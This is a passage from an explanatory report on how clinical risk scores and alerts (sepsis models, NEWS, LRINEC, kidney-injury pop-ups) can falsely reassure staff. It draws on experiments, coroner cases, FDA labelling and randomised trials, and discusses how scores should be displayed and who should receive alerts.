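A hospital can make the absence of an alert more informative by lowering the threshold, but then fewer patients go without one. At a threshold of 5, the first Epic model missed only 5% of septic patients in the North Carolina study, but it flagged about half of all admissions. The risk of sepsis among the other half was about 0.3%, compared with 2.7% overall. However, those figures include alerts that came after treatment had begun, so the absence of an alert early in a stay was less reassuring than they suggest. Hospitals usually set thresholds to keep the number of alerts manageable, and thresholds chosen for that purpose are poorly suited to ruling out a condition.

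A ward could not function if every patient received the same attention, so it is reasonable for staff to give some patients less. On the NEWS chart, the score determines how often nurses take readings. It is reasonable to see a patient with a low score later if the score has missed few cases of the condition in question among similar patients, the readings are recent and complete, and nothing at the bedside suggests a higher risk. A low score is a poor reason to dismiss a symptom that the score does not include.

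### Prescribing errors the software did not catch

Experiments with prescribing software offer the most direct evidence that silence can make people miss things. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) gave 120 Australian medical students in their last two years nine prescribing tasks each. Every task included one drug that would be dangerous for that patient. The students could use a drug reference throughout, and the researchers told them that the alerts were highly accurate but sometimes wrong, so they should always check.

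| Software | Tasks in which students missed the dangerous drug |
|---|---|
| None, and students knew it | 49% |
| Warned about the dangerous drug | 8% |
| Did not warn about it | 78% |

Working software prevented most of the errors, but students whose software failed to warn them did much worse than students with no software. One of the nine errors could have been lethal, and five others were serious. Neither interruptions nor more complicated cases made a clear difference.

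The experiment cannot show how much of the 78% was due to silence alone, because whenever the software failed to warn about the dangerous drug, it also raised a false alert about a safe one. Some students may have dealt with that alert and assumed they had found the problem. The same can happen on a ward, for example when a patient has an alert about kidney function but none about sepsis.

In another analysis, Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi found that participants spent a smaller share of their time checking drug information when they had decision support. When the support was wrong, those who checked less made more errors. This fits the idea that people leave the software to look for errors.

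These rates can be used to estimate roughly what share of dangerous prescriptions software must catch to do more good than harm. If it warns about a share *q* of them, students would miss 8.3% of those and 77.8% of the rest. The total equals the 49.1% they missed without software when *q* is about 0.41. With software that caught less than about 41% of dangerous prescriptions, these students would therefore have missed more than they did without it.

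The first Epic model caught 33% of septic patients at Michigan and the second caught 60%, so they fall on opposite sides of that line. This does not show that the first model caused harm. The students had little experience, believed the alerts were accurate and faced no real consequences, whereas nurses who distrust sepsis alerts may rely on them less. Lyell and colleagues also caution that their experiment cannot give the rate of such errors in real hospitals. The calculation does show that an alert can correctly flag some patients and still make care worse overall if it misses enough of the others.

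### Predictions withheld from 259 clinicians

Some developers have proposed that software should hide its least reliable predictions, on the assumption that clinicians will then decide as they would have without it. The Michigan group behind the 2023 vignette study tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025). As in the earlier study, participants judged the causes of each patient's breathing failure. They also chose treatments.

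Every participant worked through three cases alone and then six with an AI model's predictions. The researchers had picked out 28 predictions that were nearly all wrong. A randomly chosen group saw these displayed as usual. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in their place, along with the more accurate predictions for the same patient. The table covers only the conditions for which the model was unreliable.

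| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Missed, when the condition was present | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Diagnosed, when the condition was absent | 27% | 43% | 21% |

Withholding the wrong predictions brought overall accuracy almost back to its level without AI, but the clinicians made different mistakes. They missed 46% of the conditions present instead of 39%, a relative increase of 18% that was not statistically significant. Missed treatments rose by 35%, which was statistically significant.

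A low score is evidence, however weak, that the patient is at lower risk, but the message in this study that a prediction had been withheld gave no information about the patient. Clinicians had to answer a question correctly to show that they understood this before they could continue, so the message should not have changed their estimates at all. A deferral also differed from an ordinary missing alert because the message appeared on the screen.

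Jabbour and colleagues suggest several explanations. Some clinicians may have read the message as a sign that the condition was absent, despite the test question. The predictions still on the screen may have drawn attention to other diagnoses. Clinicians also rated these cases as slightly harder, and may have reasoned about them differently. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could also account for some of the change.

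The size of the effect cannot be applied to sepsis alerts, but the basic finding can. Trained clinicians treated fewer of the patients who needed treatment when the software gave no assessment, even though they had just confirmed that the lack of an assessment meant nothing. A low score does mean something, so it would be surprising if it had no such effect.

### Low early warning scores in very ill patients

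Most of the evidence from real wards concerns simple scores that staff can add up by hand, not AI. It shows that very ill patients can have low scores and, in some cases, that staff were reassured by them. In *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units*, Torvik, Nymo and colleagues (2025) reviewed a year of emergency transfers at a 200-bed Norwegian hospital. Of the 264 patients transferred to intensive or intermediate care, 38% had not reached a NEWS of 5, the threshold for urgent review, at any point in the preceding day. How often patients reached that threshold varied greatly depending on what was wrong with them.

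| Reason for transfer | Transfers | NEWS of 5 or more in the previous 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure | 75 | 85% |
| Sepsis | 41 | 83% |
| Abnormal heart rhythm | 25 | 48% |
| Internal bleeding | 19 | 32% |
| Kidney or electrolyte disease | 17 | 24% |
| Acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or the threat of one) | 15 | 13% |

NEWS detects changes in vital signs, and a patient can have a heart attack or bleed for some time before those signs change much. A low score therefore gives some reassurance about the lungs but very little about the heart. About one in six of the patients with low scores died in hospital.

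In each of these transfers, somebody recognised that the patient needed more care and acted despite the low score, so they are not examples of false reassurance. The study cannot show how many patients waited too long because of a low score. In *Predicting patient deterioration by nurse intuition*, Zhao, Zhao and Liu (2024) recommend using NEWS together with a scale that records what nurses notice, such as a patient's gaze and skin colour. The scale would give staff a second signal for patients whose vital signs are still normal, but it comes from a single hospital and needs testing elsewhere.

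*Recognising and responding to critically unwell patients*, a report by HSIB, then England's patient safety investigator, found that staff were reassured in the case of a 58-year-old woman. She came to an emergency department in 2017 with severe abdominal pain, 13 days after surgery for a perforated ulcer. At 17:10 her blood pressure dropped and her early warning score rose to 7. Staff gave her fluids, her blood pressure recovered and the score fell. The score rose again when the first litre ran out and fell to 3 during the second. A nurse recorded that her blood pressure had "improved".

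Staff told the investigators that they took the lower score as a sign that she was improving. They considered her low risk and sent her to a surgical ward with a porter but no nurse. The handover form gave her latest score but not the earlier swings. Ward staff tried repeatedly to measure her blood pressure but could not. HSIB suggests that the ward nurse may have been less worried because the patient had arrived without a clinical escort. By the time the critical care team saw her, more than two hours after the move, she was close to cardiac arrest. Scar tissue had blocked her bowel, and she died early the next morning.

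The score of 3 accurately summarised her readings at that moment, but the fluids had raised her blood pressure without treating the cause. NEWS adds points when a patient needs oxygen but not when a patient needs fluids, so the treatment made her look safer. The lack of an escort also reassured ward staff who had not seen the score, because it suggested that somebody had judged her stable.

A high score that never changes can also lose its effect. Graetz, Giannars and colleagues (2021), in *Clinician Emotions Surrounding Pediatric Oncology Patient Deterioration*, interviewed 83 clinicians at children's cancer hospitals in Memphis and Guatemala City. In Memphis, staff of every profession described growing used to children whose warning scores were always raised. One nurse said "we get like, comfortable with a four or a five", although the vital signs behind such scores were not normal. Nobody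 in Guatemala City described this, even though each nurse there looked after two to three times as many patients, so a heavy workload is not an obvious explanation. One clinician there said that a score of zero meant "I presume everything is fine". Interviews cannot measure how common either reaction is.

Clinicians can also lower the score themselves. *Della Calvey* (Saunders, 2026), a coroner's report from Wales, describes a 78-year-old woman whom paramedics saw at home in January 2025. She had an infection that was not clearing up, had fallen twice and was far below her usual condition. Her NEWS was 5, which would have required admission to an acute hospital. The paramedic and staff at a local health board centre agreed to lower it to 3 because she had chronic lung disease, which often reduces oxygen levels, but nobody knew her normal oxygen level. She stayed at home and died of sepsis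 six days later. The coroner found that she should have gone to hospital but could not conclude that this would probably have saved her.

The advisory system worked as designed, in that clinicians reviewed its output and used their judgement to adjust it. They based the adjustment on a general fact about lung disease instead of a fact about this patient, and it lowered the score to a level that no longer required action. The coroner heard that lowering scores in this way was not unusual.

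### The LRINEC score at Royal Stoke

A case from Royal Stoke University Hospital in England shows how a low score for one disease can lower concern about a patient who has another. A 63-year-old man came in on 2 January 2024 with an infected cut on his foot and a swollen leg, and staff began treatment for sepsis. Two days later a consultant diagnosed a severe invasive soft tissue infection, and surgeons amputated his leg below the knee. He died the next day.

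The family's solicitors, RWK Goodman, write in *Prevention of Future Deaths report secured after death of grandfather* (2025) that the doctors had considered necrotising fasciitis, a fast-moving infection that destroys tissue under the skin. The doctors calculated his LRINEC score, which uses blood tests to help distinguish that disease from milder infections. They got 1, when the correct score was 5, and thought the disease unlikely. The solicitors write that the error left the team "falsely reassured", so nobody treated an MRI scan as urgent, and it never took place.

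The area coroner's own report (Serrano, 2025) gives a different account and does not mention LRINEC. It records that an orthopaedic registrar did order an urgent scan, and it attributes the delay to a lack of knowledge about severe soft tissue infections that resemble necrotising fasciitis but are distinct from it. Royal Stoke University Hospital (2025) does not mention the score in its reply either, but promises more training and earlier review by senior doctors.

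The two accounts can both be true. Doctors who did not know about the related infections would have been more likely to be reassured once a score seemed to rule out the infection they did know about. But only the solicitors say the score played a part, and they represent the family in a claim against the hospital. They also report evidence that earlier surgery would have raised the man's chance of survival, while the coroner concluded that nobody could say it would have changed the outcome.

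Correcting the LRINEC score to 5 might not have been enough, because doctors usually start to suspect necrotising fasciitis at 6. The coroner also gave the cause of death as a severe invasive soft tissue infection, which the evidence at the inquest distinguished from necrotising fasciitis. If that distinction is correct, the low score was accurate for the disease it was meant to detect. The mistake was to use it to decide how urgently the patient needed a scan.

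### Why nobody knows how often this happens

Nobody seems to have measured how often a low AI score or a missing AI alert leads to harm. Validation studies count the patients a model missed, but they don't measure whether staff treated those patients later than they would have without the software. Many of the 1,709 septic patients the model failed to flag at Michigan may have received prompt treatment from doctors who never looked at a score.

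Alert logs are of little help in detecting false reassurance because they record only alerts. If no alert fires, the nurse visits an hour later than usual and the patient gets worse, the log will have no entry and the patient's record will show only the deterioration. Hospitals may store low scores, but someone has to search the records of patients who deteriorated to find them. Even then, the records rarely show whether anyone saw the score or felt reassured by it.

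The Sepsis-3 definition relies on doctors' orders for cultures and antibiotics, so it can completely hide the worst cases of false reassurance. If a doctor orders neither for an infected patient, partly because of a low score, the study will classify the patient as free of sepsis. The low score then counts as a true negative and raises the software's negative predictive value.

Coroners find some of these cases at inquests, but only after a death, and they may be looking for something else. The coroner's report from Royal Stoke, for example, does not mention the LRINEC score.

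A hospital that has run a model silently could test for false reassurance when it turns the alerts on. Among patients who deteriorated without ever reaching the alert threshold, it could compare the wait for a doctor before and after the change. It could measure the wait from the first clearly abnormal reading, to avoid relying on a doctor's suspicion of infection. A longer wait after the change would suggest false reassurance, though it could also mean that staff were busy answering alerts about other patients. Interviewing the nurses involved soon after each case might help to distinguish the two explanations.

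## Disclaimers and the display of scores

A hospital can change the words and colours around a score without changing the model or the threshold, so rewording is the easiest remedy for false reassurance. However, many of the warnings that come with sepsis and deterioration software address other mistakes.

### The mistakes that disclaimers address

Some disclaimers warn clinicians not to treat a high score as proof of disease. The Sepsis ImmunoScore scores patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis. When FDA (2024) authorised it, the agency also required the labels of later products of the same type to state that the output should not be the "sole basis to determine the presence of sepsis or risk of developing sepsis".

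Other disclaimers tell clinicians to rely on their own judgement. The software eCART predicts whether a ward patient will die or move to intensive care in the next 24 hours. Its FDA clearance, transcribed by the consultancy Innolitics in *eCARTv5 Clinical Deterioration Suite* (2024), states that eCART "does not replace the standard of care or clinical judgment". The Royal College of Physicians makes the same point about NEWS.

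A third kind of disclaimer tells clinicians when the software may not work. Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* (2026), another transcript, lists patients for whom the product is unvalidated, including children, maternity patients, anyone who had surgery in the past 90 minutes, and trauma patients who are not yet stable.

*Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users with model facts* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) includes a one-page label for the Sepsis Watch model that sets similar limits. The label warns against using the model after a patient's first episode of sepsis, using it in intensive care without further evaluation, and assigning treatment automatically.

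Sendak and colleagues designed the label after a discussion about a different model, which predicted death in hospital. The team had built that model to prompt early conversations about the goals of care, and someone asked whether it could also help decide who went to intensive care. They recalled an earlier pneumonia model that had rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. Those patients had done well because hospitals sent them to intensive care. A low score can therefore reflect the treatment that similar patients received, and staff who treated a patient less intensively because of a low score would be withholding the care that had lowered the risk.

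| Mistake | Disclaimer | Example | Does the example cover a low score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating a high score as proof of disease | Not a diagnosis | ImmunoScore: not the "sole basis" for determining whether a patient has sepsis or is at risk of it | Not explicitly |
| Letting the score make the decision | Use clinical judgement | eCART: does not replace clinical judgement | In principle, but it does not mention one |
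| Using the score where it may not work | Not valid for this patient or with these data | Bayesian Health: not validated in maternity patients | Yes, if staff remember the exception |
| Treating a low score as an all-clear | A low score does not exclude disease | Not among FDA's required statements | Yes |

FDA knew about the risk in the last row. Its order for the ImmunoScore lists a wrongly low category, "resulting in delayed or ineffective treatment", among the risks to health, and includes labelling among the remedies. The labelling rules require manufacturers to explain how to interpret the output but don't require a specific warning about low scores, though a manufacturer can add one.

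The "sole basis" statement does not mention low scores, and a busy doctor could easily take it as a caution about high ones only. A lawyer might argue that it covers low scores too, since a doctor who decides against antibiotics because of a low score is using the score to determine the patient's risk.

FDA's other required statement is more useful here. It tells clinicians not to use the software to monitor a patient's response to treatment. In the case HSIB investigated, staff made a similar mistake with a simpler score, taking its fall during treatment as a sign of recovery.

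### Whether warnings change what clinicians do

A label has to be tested to show that it works. Sendak and colleagues write that theirs "requires rigorous testing and evaluation" and is not ready for immediate adoption. They also note that risk communication researchers advise against relying on words alone.

Regulators have increased the information that vendors must provide. From January 2025, US rules required vendors of electronic records to disclose 31 facts about the AI products they distribute, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *'Model Facts' v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*. The institute's updated template, *Model Facts* (2025), has a field for whether the model "informs, augments, or replaces clinical judgment". This could help a hospital committee choose software, but a nurse is unlikely to look it up during a shift.

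The FDA requires developers of sepsis software to show that users can interpret the results correctly. Bayesian Health tested whether users understood its product well enough to carry out critical tasks. Such tests are worthwhile, but a clinician can understand a warning and still act as if it were not there. Clinicians did this in the withheld-prediction study by Jabbour and colleagues, and they missed more of the treatments that patients needed.

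The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues supports the same conclusion, because students missed most of the dangerous drugs that the software did not flag, even though they were told to always check. The cautions were clearly not enough in either experiment. They may have helped somewhat, but neither experiment included a group that did the same task without the caution.

Another weakness of a general disclaimer is that it is identical for every patient. Clinicians accept fewer reminders when more of them are repeats, and they probably stop reading a repeated footer too. Information about the particular case may work better. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, physicians scored higher when they saw general accuracy figures and a reliability rating for each case, though the trial concerned a language model's advice and did not test low scores.

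Researchers can test labels in randomised trials. Sendak and colleagues point to "Drug Facts" boxes, which summarise a medicine's benefits and harms and have been evaluated in several such trials. A comparable trial of a low-score warning would need to count unnecessary tests as well as missed cases, because a warning could reduce missed cases simply by making doctors investigate everyone.

### Numbers and the words beside them

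The ImmunoScore runs from 0 to 100 but, like Epic's sepsis score, is not a percentage. According to its labelling, a score of 20 does not mean a 20% chance of sepsis. A given number also means different things on different systems.

| System | What a score of 50 means |
|---|---|
| Sepsis ImmunoScore | "High" category, explained as "Sepsis likely" |
| Epic Deterioration Index at RWJBarnabas | Yellow, the middle of three tiers |
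| eCART | Well below the default threshold for moderate risk, which is 93 |

The eCART number is so different because its developers scaled it by specificity. At a threshold of 93, about 93% of scores not followed by deterioration would fall below it. A patient can score 90 and still not count as even moderate risk. A nurse from a hospital with another system could easily misread that number. eCART partly solves this by showing the odds of deterioration in the next 24 hours beside the score.

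Categories save the clinician from interpreting a number, but the words can also mislead. Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore* (2024), a transcript of FDA's decision summary, gives the results for 698 patients.

| Category | Explanation | Patients | Had sepsis or developed it within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Sepsis unlikely | 232 | 7 (3%) |
| Medium | Sepsis possible | 157 | 20 (13%) |
| High | Sepsis likely | 276 | 101 (37%) |
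| Very high | Sepsis very likely | 33 | 23 (70%) |

Most patients in the "Sepsis likely" category did not have sepsis. The "Sepsis unlikely" label is accurate and informative, because 3% of patients in that category had sepsis, compared with 22% of all patients. But whether 3% is low enough to stop looking for sepsis depends on how dangerous a delay would be, which the label does not convey. "7 of 232 patients with scores like this had sepsis" gives the same result without suggesting that no further investigation is needed.

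The FDA was concerned that the seven septic patients in the low category could have had their treatment delayed. It was partly reassured because none of them died, compared with 13% of all septic patients in the study, and only one went to intensive care within 24 hours. But seven patients are too few to show much. If each had a 13% risk of dying, there would still have been a 38% chance that none died.

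Their doctors also never saw the score, because the researchers calculated it afterwards, partly from frozen blood samples. A "Sepsis unlikely" message therefore could not have affected these patients' care, and their outcomes cannot show what would happen if doctors saw that message and waited.

### Green, yellow and red in New Jersey

RWJBarnabas divides the Epic Deterioration Index into three tiers, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Scores from 0 to 30 are green, 31 to 59 are yellow, and 60 or more are red. A red score triggers the text to the rapid response team.

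Green on this scale means only that the model estimated a lower risk from the data it had, although outside hospitals it usually means "safe to go ahead". In the seven-hospital study of the same index, half of the patients who deteriorated were below a threshold of 41, so they would have been green or in the lower part of yellow. The study does not report how many were below 31. RWJBarnabas adjusted its alerts to its own patients, so the share there may differ.

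The chief medical officer, Andy Anderson, told Becker's about the index: "It's like the machine is rounding on you constantly". The comparison conveys how often the software recalculates the score, which is about every 20 minutes. But a doctor on a ward round looks at the patient, whereas the software may be reusing old readings. Staff who think of the software as a colleague on a round could take green to mean that someone has checked the patient.

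The published accounts do not show that a green score misled anyone at RWJBarnabas. Colour also helps staff scan a long list. If the green were removed, nurses could still see that a patient was neither yellow nor red, but they would no longer see an apparent endorsement that the model's accuracy may not justify. A neutral grey seems the better choice for the lowest tier, though this is an untested judgement.

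### What clinicians say about score displays

Butler, Doubleday and colleagues (2025), in *Be Really Careful about That*, showed prototype displays of deterioration scores to 15 experienced doctors and nurses and interviewed them for about an hour each. The clinicians found colour useful for showing how serious a score was. But one physician warned that records already use colour and bold type to direct attention, and that clinicians would not adjust to a second scheme "in a stressful moment".

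Several clinicians wanted to see how the score had changed over time. One physician said of a high score that was falling, "I'm probably not going to pull my attention to that". Using the trend this way is sensible when choosing between patients, but it can also cause false reassurance. For the woman in the HSIB case, a downward arrow showing a falling score would have been accurate while the fluids were temporarily raising her blood pressure.

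Another physician described a similar problem with a single reading. A doctor discharged a patient with an excellent oxygen level, unaware that the patient was receiving supplemental oxygen. The emergency department then added the oxygen flow to its display. Showing the treatment next to the reading gives clinicians a reason to doubt a normal result that depends on the treatment.

Clinicians differed on how much they wanted to know about the factors contributing to a score. Some wanted only a rough indication of what was driving it. One physician saw no use in a long list that included minor factors such as chloride, but wanted to know whether a score came mostly from the patient's age, which nobody could change, or from low blood pressure, which staff could treat. The ImmunoScore screen lists factors that raise the score and factors that lower it, with each value and its collection time.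 FDA's example lists a white cell count of 11.5 among the factors lowering the risk, although this is slightly above the usual range and doctors normally see a raised count as a possible sign of infection. The software measures each factor's effect against the average risk among its training patients, all of whom had a blood culture for suspected infection. This may be why a slightly raised count lowered the score, but a clinician could still mistake the list for evidence against infection.

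Some clinicians may barely notice the score. In *Clinician perspectives on how situational context and augmented intelligence design features impact* (2024), 12 clinicians worked through simulated sepsis cases in an electronic record that displayed a deterioration score. They did not mention the score in their first case until the interviewers asked about it. They were unsure how to interpret it and based their decisions mainly on the clinical data.

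That is mildly reassuring, since a score cannot make clinicians less careful if they don't use it. But the clinicians were studying one patient at a time, with an interviewer present. They thought the score would be most useful in a list of many patients, to help decide whom to see first. In that list, a low score would delay a visit the most, and clinicians would see it with the least information about the patient.

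These are small studies of what clinicians prefer and say they would do. Neither compared how many sick patients clinicians caught with different displays.

### Showing nothing below the threshold

The Bayesian Health product shows "Sepsis Risk High" when a patient crosses the threshold and no flag otherwise. This avoids the false reassurance that a low-risk label can give and keeps the screen uncluttered, but staff can still take the absence of a flag as a sign that the patient is at low risk.

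Because the software produces no output below the threshold, the company did not calculate a negative predictive value for individual predictions, but its counts by hospital encounter allow a rough estimate. Of 233 encounters with sepsis, 185 had a flag within 24 hours of its onset and 48 did not. Another 6,715 encounters had neither sepsis nor a flag. The risk of sepsis without a timely flag was therefore 48 in 6,763, or 0.7%, compared with 3% overall. That is a substantial reduction, but the software still gave no timely flag in about one in five encounters with sepsis.

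An empty space can also mean that the software had too little data. The ImmunoScore handles missing data better. It requires 12 of its 22 inputs, including blood pressure, and can estimate the other ten. If a required result has not arrived after three and a half hours, the screen shows "No Result" and names the missing test. So if staff could not measure a patient's blood pressure, the patient would not appear to be low risk.

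### Rewriting a low-score message

Suppose a hospital's sepsis model alerts at a score of 25 and catches 60% of septic patients. At 14:20, a nurse opens the record of a patient who has been receiving intravenous fluids since 09:30. Staff last took vital signs at 10:05, and nobody has measured lactate. The screen shows a green box:

> Sepsis risk: LOW (12). Not a diagnosis. Use clinical judgement.

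The hospital could improve this message in six steps.

1. Replace the green box with a grey one. Green suggests safety, and the software has not established that. The interviews support the idea that clinicians respond to colour, but the choice of grey is a judgement.
2. Replace "Sepsis risk: LOW" with "No sepsis alert" and give the threshold. The new wording describes what the software did and does not sound like a conclusion about the patient. This is also a judgement.
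3. Give the time of the readings. The patient may have changed in the four hours since. One physician in the interviews by Butler and colleagues wanted old laboratory results greyed out, which is evidence of a preference but not of better care.
4. Name the missing lactate test. FDA recommends that decision support software show missing or unexpected data, and the ImmunoScore already does so. Both are precedents, not evidence that clinicians respond.
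5. Show that the patient is receiving fluids, which may be keeping the score low. The HSIB case and the discharged patient on oxygen show how this can go wrong, but two cases cannot show that the extra line would prevent it.
6. Replace the general disclaimer with the share of septic patients the alert misses, and tell the nurse what to do if worried. The figure should come from the hospital's own validation. The accuracy of the figure rests on evidence, while the expectation that it will change behaviour is a judgement.

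The result would be:

> No sepsis alert. Score 12; alerts start at 25.
> Vital signs from 10:05. Lactate not measured. On IV fluids since 09:30.
> This alert misses about 4 in 10 patients with sepsis. If you are worried, ask for a medical review whatever the score.

The new message is longer, but FDA advises developers to avoid information overload and put the most relevant details first. If a patient list has room for only one line, the hospital should still include the time of the readings and mention the missing test, because "No sepsis alert" alone would be nearly as reassuring as the green box. The message should also stay passive, because interrupting staff for every patient with a low score would add far more alerts than the model itself produces.

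The last line could also make staff distrust the alert's warnings. A nurse who reads many times a day that the alert misses four in ten septic patients may start to doubt high scores too, although the miss rate doesn't show whether a high score is correct. The hospital could test this by randomly assigning wards to the old or new message and comparing how quickly doctors saw septic patients with low scores, how quickly staff responded to high scores, and how many patients without sepsis had unnecessary tests.

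## Who receives the alert, and what happens to patients

Sending an alert to a different person can change the result, even if the model, threshold and wording stay the same. A doctor with the patient's record open can order a test at once, but may have opened the record for another reason. A nurse in a control room has time to study the record but cannot see the patient.

### Five places for an alert

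| Who receives the alert | Example | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribers, as a pop-up | Kidney-injury alerts at Yale's hospitals | The reader can change the orders immediately | It interrupts everyone who opens the record |
| Anyone who looks at a list | Coloured scores in Seoul | It interrupts nobody | Busy staff may not look |
| The bedside nurse | Duke's earlier NEWS alerts | The nurse can examine the patient within minutes | The work falls on someone already looking after several patients |
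| Nurse and doctor together | The Stanford alert | They have to compare what each knows | It takes up two people's time |
| A separate team, which screens alerts first | Duke's current alerts | Ward staff hear only about patients who need them | The hospital has to staff the team |

Duke Health in North Carolina has tried two of these arrangements. According to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, its NEWS alerts did not reduce deaths or unexpected transfers to intensive care, and they caused alarm fatigue among frontline nurses. Since May 2025, Duke University Hospital has used a machine-learned model on its intermediate and step-down units, for patients who need more care than an ordinary ward provides. When the model predicts a high risk that a patient will deteriorate in the next 12 hours, the system pages the charge nurse of a separate response team.

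Duke Raleigh Hospital has a similar arrangement, in which a nurse from a rounding team reads the patient's chart and then briefly assesses the patient at the bedside. If the patient is getting worse, the nurse calls the rapid response team and confers with the senior doctor. If there is only some concern, the nurse tells the ward doctor and the bedside nurse. Either way, the patient goes on the rounding nurse's list for the next 24 hours.

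Duke University Hospital's response team gets 8.7 pages a day, by the institute's count. The team received 3,966 pages between May 2025 and mid-April 2026, or about 12 a day, so the rate may have fallen as the hospital adjusted the system. Someone whose job is to answer the pages can manage either rate, but the hospital has to pay for that work. Duke is still studying whether the alerts improve patients' outcomes.

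Kaiser Permanente's central monitoring team may also remove many false alarms before they reach the bedside, which could explain why Elven Mitchell estimated a lower false alarm rate than is usual for sepsis models. But Kaiser's alerts may differ from those models in other ways.

### Pausing repeat alerts

Duke's software recalculates the risk every 20 minutes, so a patient who stayed above the threshold all day could trigger 72 pages. To prevent this, the system pauses all pages about a patient for six hours after each one, which limits them to four a day. The pause was originally four hours. Even with the pauses, patients who triggered at least one page at Duke University Hospital averaged 2.8 per stay.

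When a clinician responds to an alert, the system can pause it for everyone treating the patient or only for that clinician. At the Yale hospitals, a prescriber who agreed or disagreed with a kidney-injury alert did not see it again for 48 hours, but every other prescriber who opened the record still did. A typical patient's alerts reached seven prescribers. The system generated 226,316 alerts for 6,030 patients, or about 38 each. But roughly half of those patients were in a comparison group whose alerts stayed hidden, so nobody could respond to them and trigger a pause.

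Duke's method produces far fewer alerts, but it depends on the person who gets the first page. If a patient seems stable at noon and deteriorates at one o'clock, the system will not send another page until six. At the Tufts hospitals, an eight-hour pause also made the remaining sepsis predictions less accurate. Duke Raleigh's rule that the nurse keeps each flagged patient on the rounding list therefore makes sense alongside the pause, because someone will look again even if no page arrives. A hospital could also let a sharp rise in the score end the pause early, but this would need testing.

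### Kidney-injury pop-ups in a randomised trial

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function, which doctors detect from a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested whether telling prescribers about the condition helped patients. They randomly assigned 6,030 adults with the condition at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island to one of two groups. For half the patients, a pop-up appeared when a prescriber opened the record, with a link to a set of low-risk tests. For the rest, the software recorded the alert without showing it to prescribers.

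| | Alert | Usual care | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worsening injury, dialysis or death within 14 days, all hospitals | 21.3% | 20.9% | 1.02 (0.93 to 1.13) |
| Death within 14 days, four teaching hospitals | 7.9% | 9.0% | 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06) |
| Death within 14 days, two non-teaching hospitals | 15.6% | 8.6% | 1.82 (1.22 to 2.72) |

Prescribers noticed the alerts. For patients in the alert group, they were more likely to record the kidney injury and to order intravenous fluids (38.4%, compared with 34.8% of the other patients). But these changes did not improve outcomes overall.

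At the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 patients died in the alert group and 33 in the other group, out of about 380 in each. Wilson and colleagues found that additional fluids, particular drugs, the type of clinician who saw the alert and the number of other alerts did not explain the difference. They suggest that the alert may have distracted doctors from more important problems, or pushed them to do something unnecessary for fear of legal trouble if they did nothing.

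The result could also be due to chance. Before the alerts began at these two hospitals, the researchers had planned to look for differences between hospitals, but they grouped hospitals by teaching status only after seeing the results. Adjusting for differences between patients lowered the relative risk of death to 1.58, which was still statistically significant. The death rate at these hospitals two years earlier had also been 8.6%, so the comparison group's rate was not unusually low. Wilson and colleagues treat the finding as a hypothesis to test, which seems right for a result based on 92 deaths. The trial had gone ahead without patients' consent because the alert seemed to carry minimal risk, and the researchers concluded that this assumption had "proved incorrect".

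Random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups differed much at the start, and the alert was the only planned difference in their care. However, the same doctors treated patients in both groups and might have applied what they learned from the alerts to everyone, which would hide some of the benefit. The pop-up also gave no patient-specific advice and did not go to nurses or pharmacists. The trial is therefore strong evidence against alerts that only notify prescribers, but not against every kidney alert.

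Weaker studies of kidney alerts had been more favourable. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, a later trial, notes that seven of ten earlier non-randomised studies reported better outcomes, while three randomised trials suggested less benefit and sometimes harm. A meta-analysis, *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, found that alerts did not clearly reduce deaths and were associated with more dialysis, though perhaps with less progression of the injury. Some of the non-randomised studies may have tested better alerts, but the same pattern would appear if care was improving anyway and researchers credited the software.

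### Sepsis screening on Saudi wards

The SCREEN trial tested sepsis alerts at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia between October 2019 and July 2021. The alerts used a simple rule called qSOFA, based on fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. When a patient had two of these signs within 12 hours, nurses and doctors saw an alert with instructions for assessing and treating possible sepsis.

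SCREEN was a stepped-wedge trial, in which every ward starts without the intervention and adopts it at a randomly chosen time. *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* describes how the researchers divided 45 wards into nine groups of five. All began with silent alerts, and the groups switched to visible ones one at a time. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) puts the final number of patients at 60,055. The table uses results compiled by Critical Care Reviews, a site that summarises trials.

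| | Visible alerts | Silent alerts | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | 0.85 (0.77 to 0.93) |
| Rapid response team activation | 4.8% | 4.3% | 0.96 (0.89 to 1.04) |
| Emergency call for a cardiac or respiratory arrest | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.24 (1.02 to 1.50) |
| New dialysis or similar kidney treatment | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.20 (1.11 to 1.31) |
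| New *Clostridioides difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.30 (1.03 to 1.65) |

The ratio for deaths is a relative risk, and the others are odds ratios. The death rates were almost identical before adjustment, so the 15% reduction appears only after statistical adjustment. Some adjustment was necessary because most of the patients with visible alerts came later, when the pandemic had changed the mix of patients on the wards. COVID-19 was the admission diagnosis for 11.8% of them, compared with 5.2% of the others. If the model did not fully account for the pandemic's effects on these hospitals, the estimate could be too high or too low.

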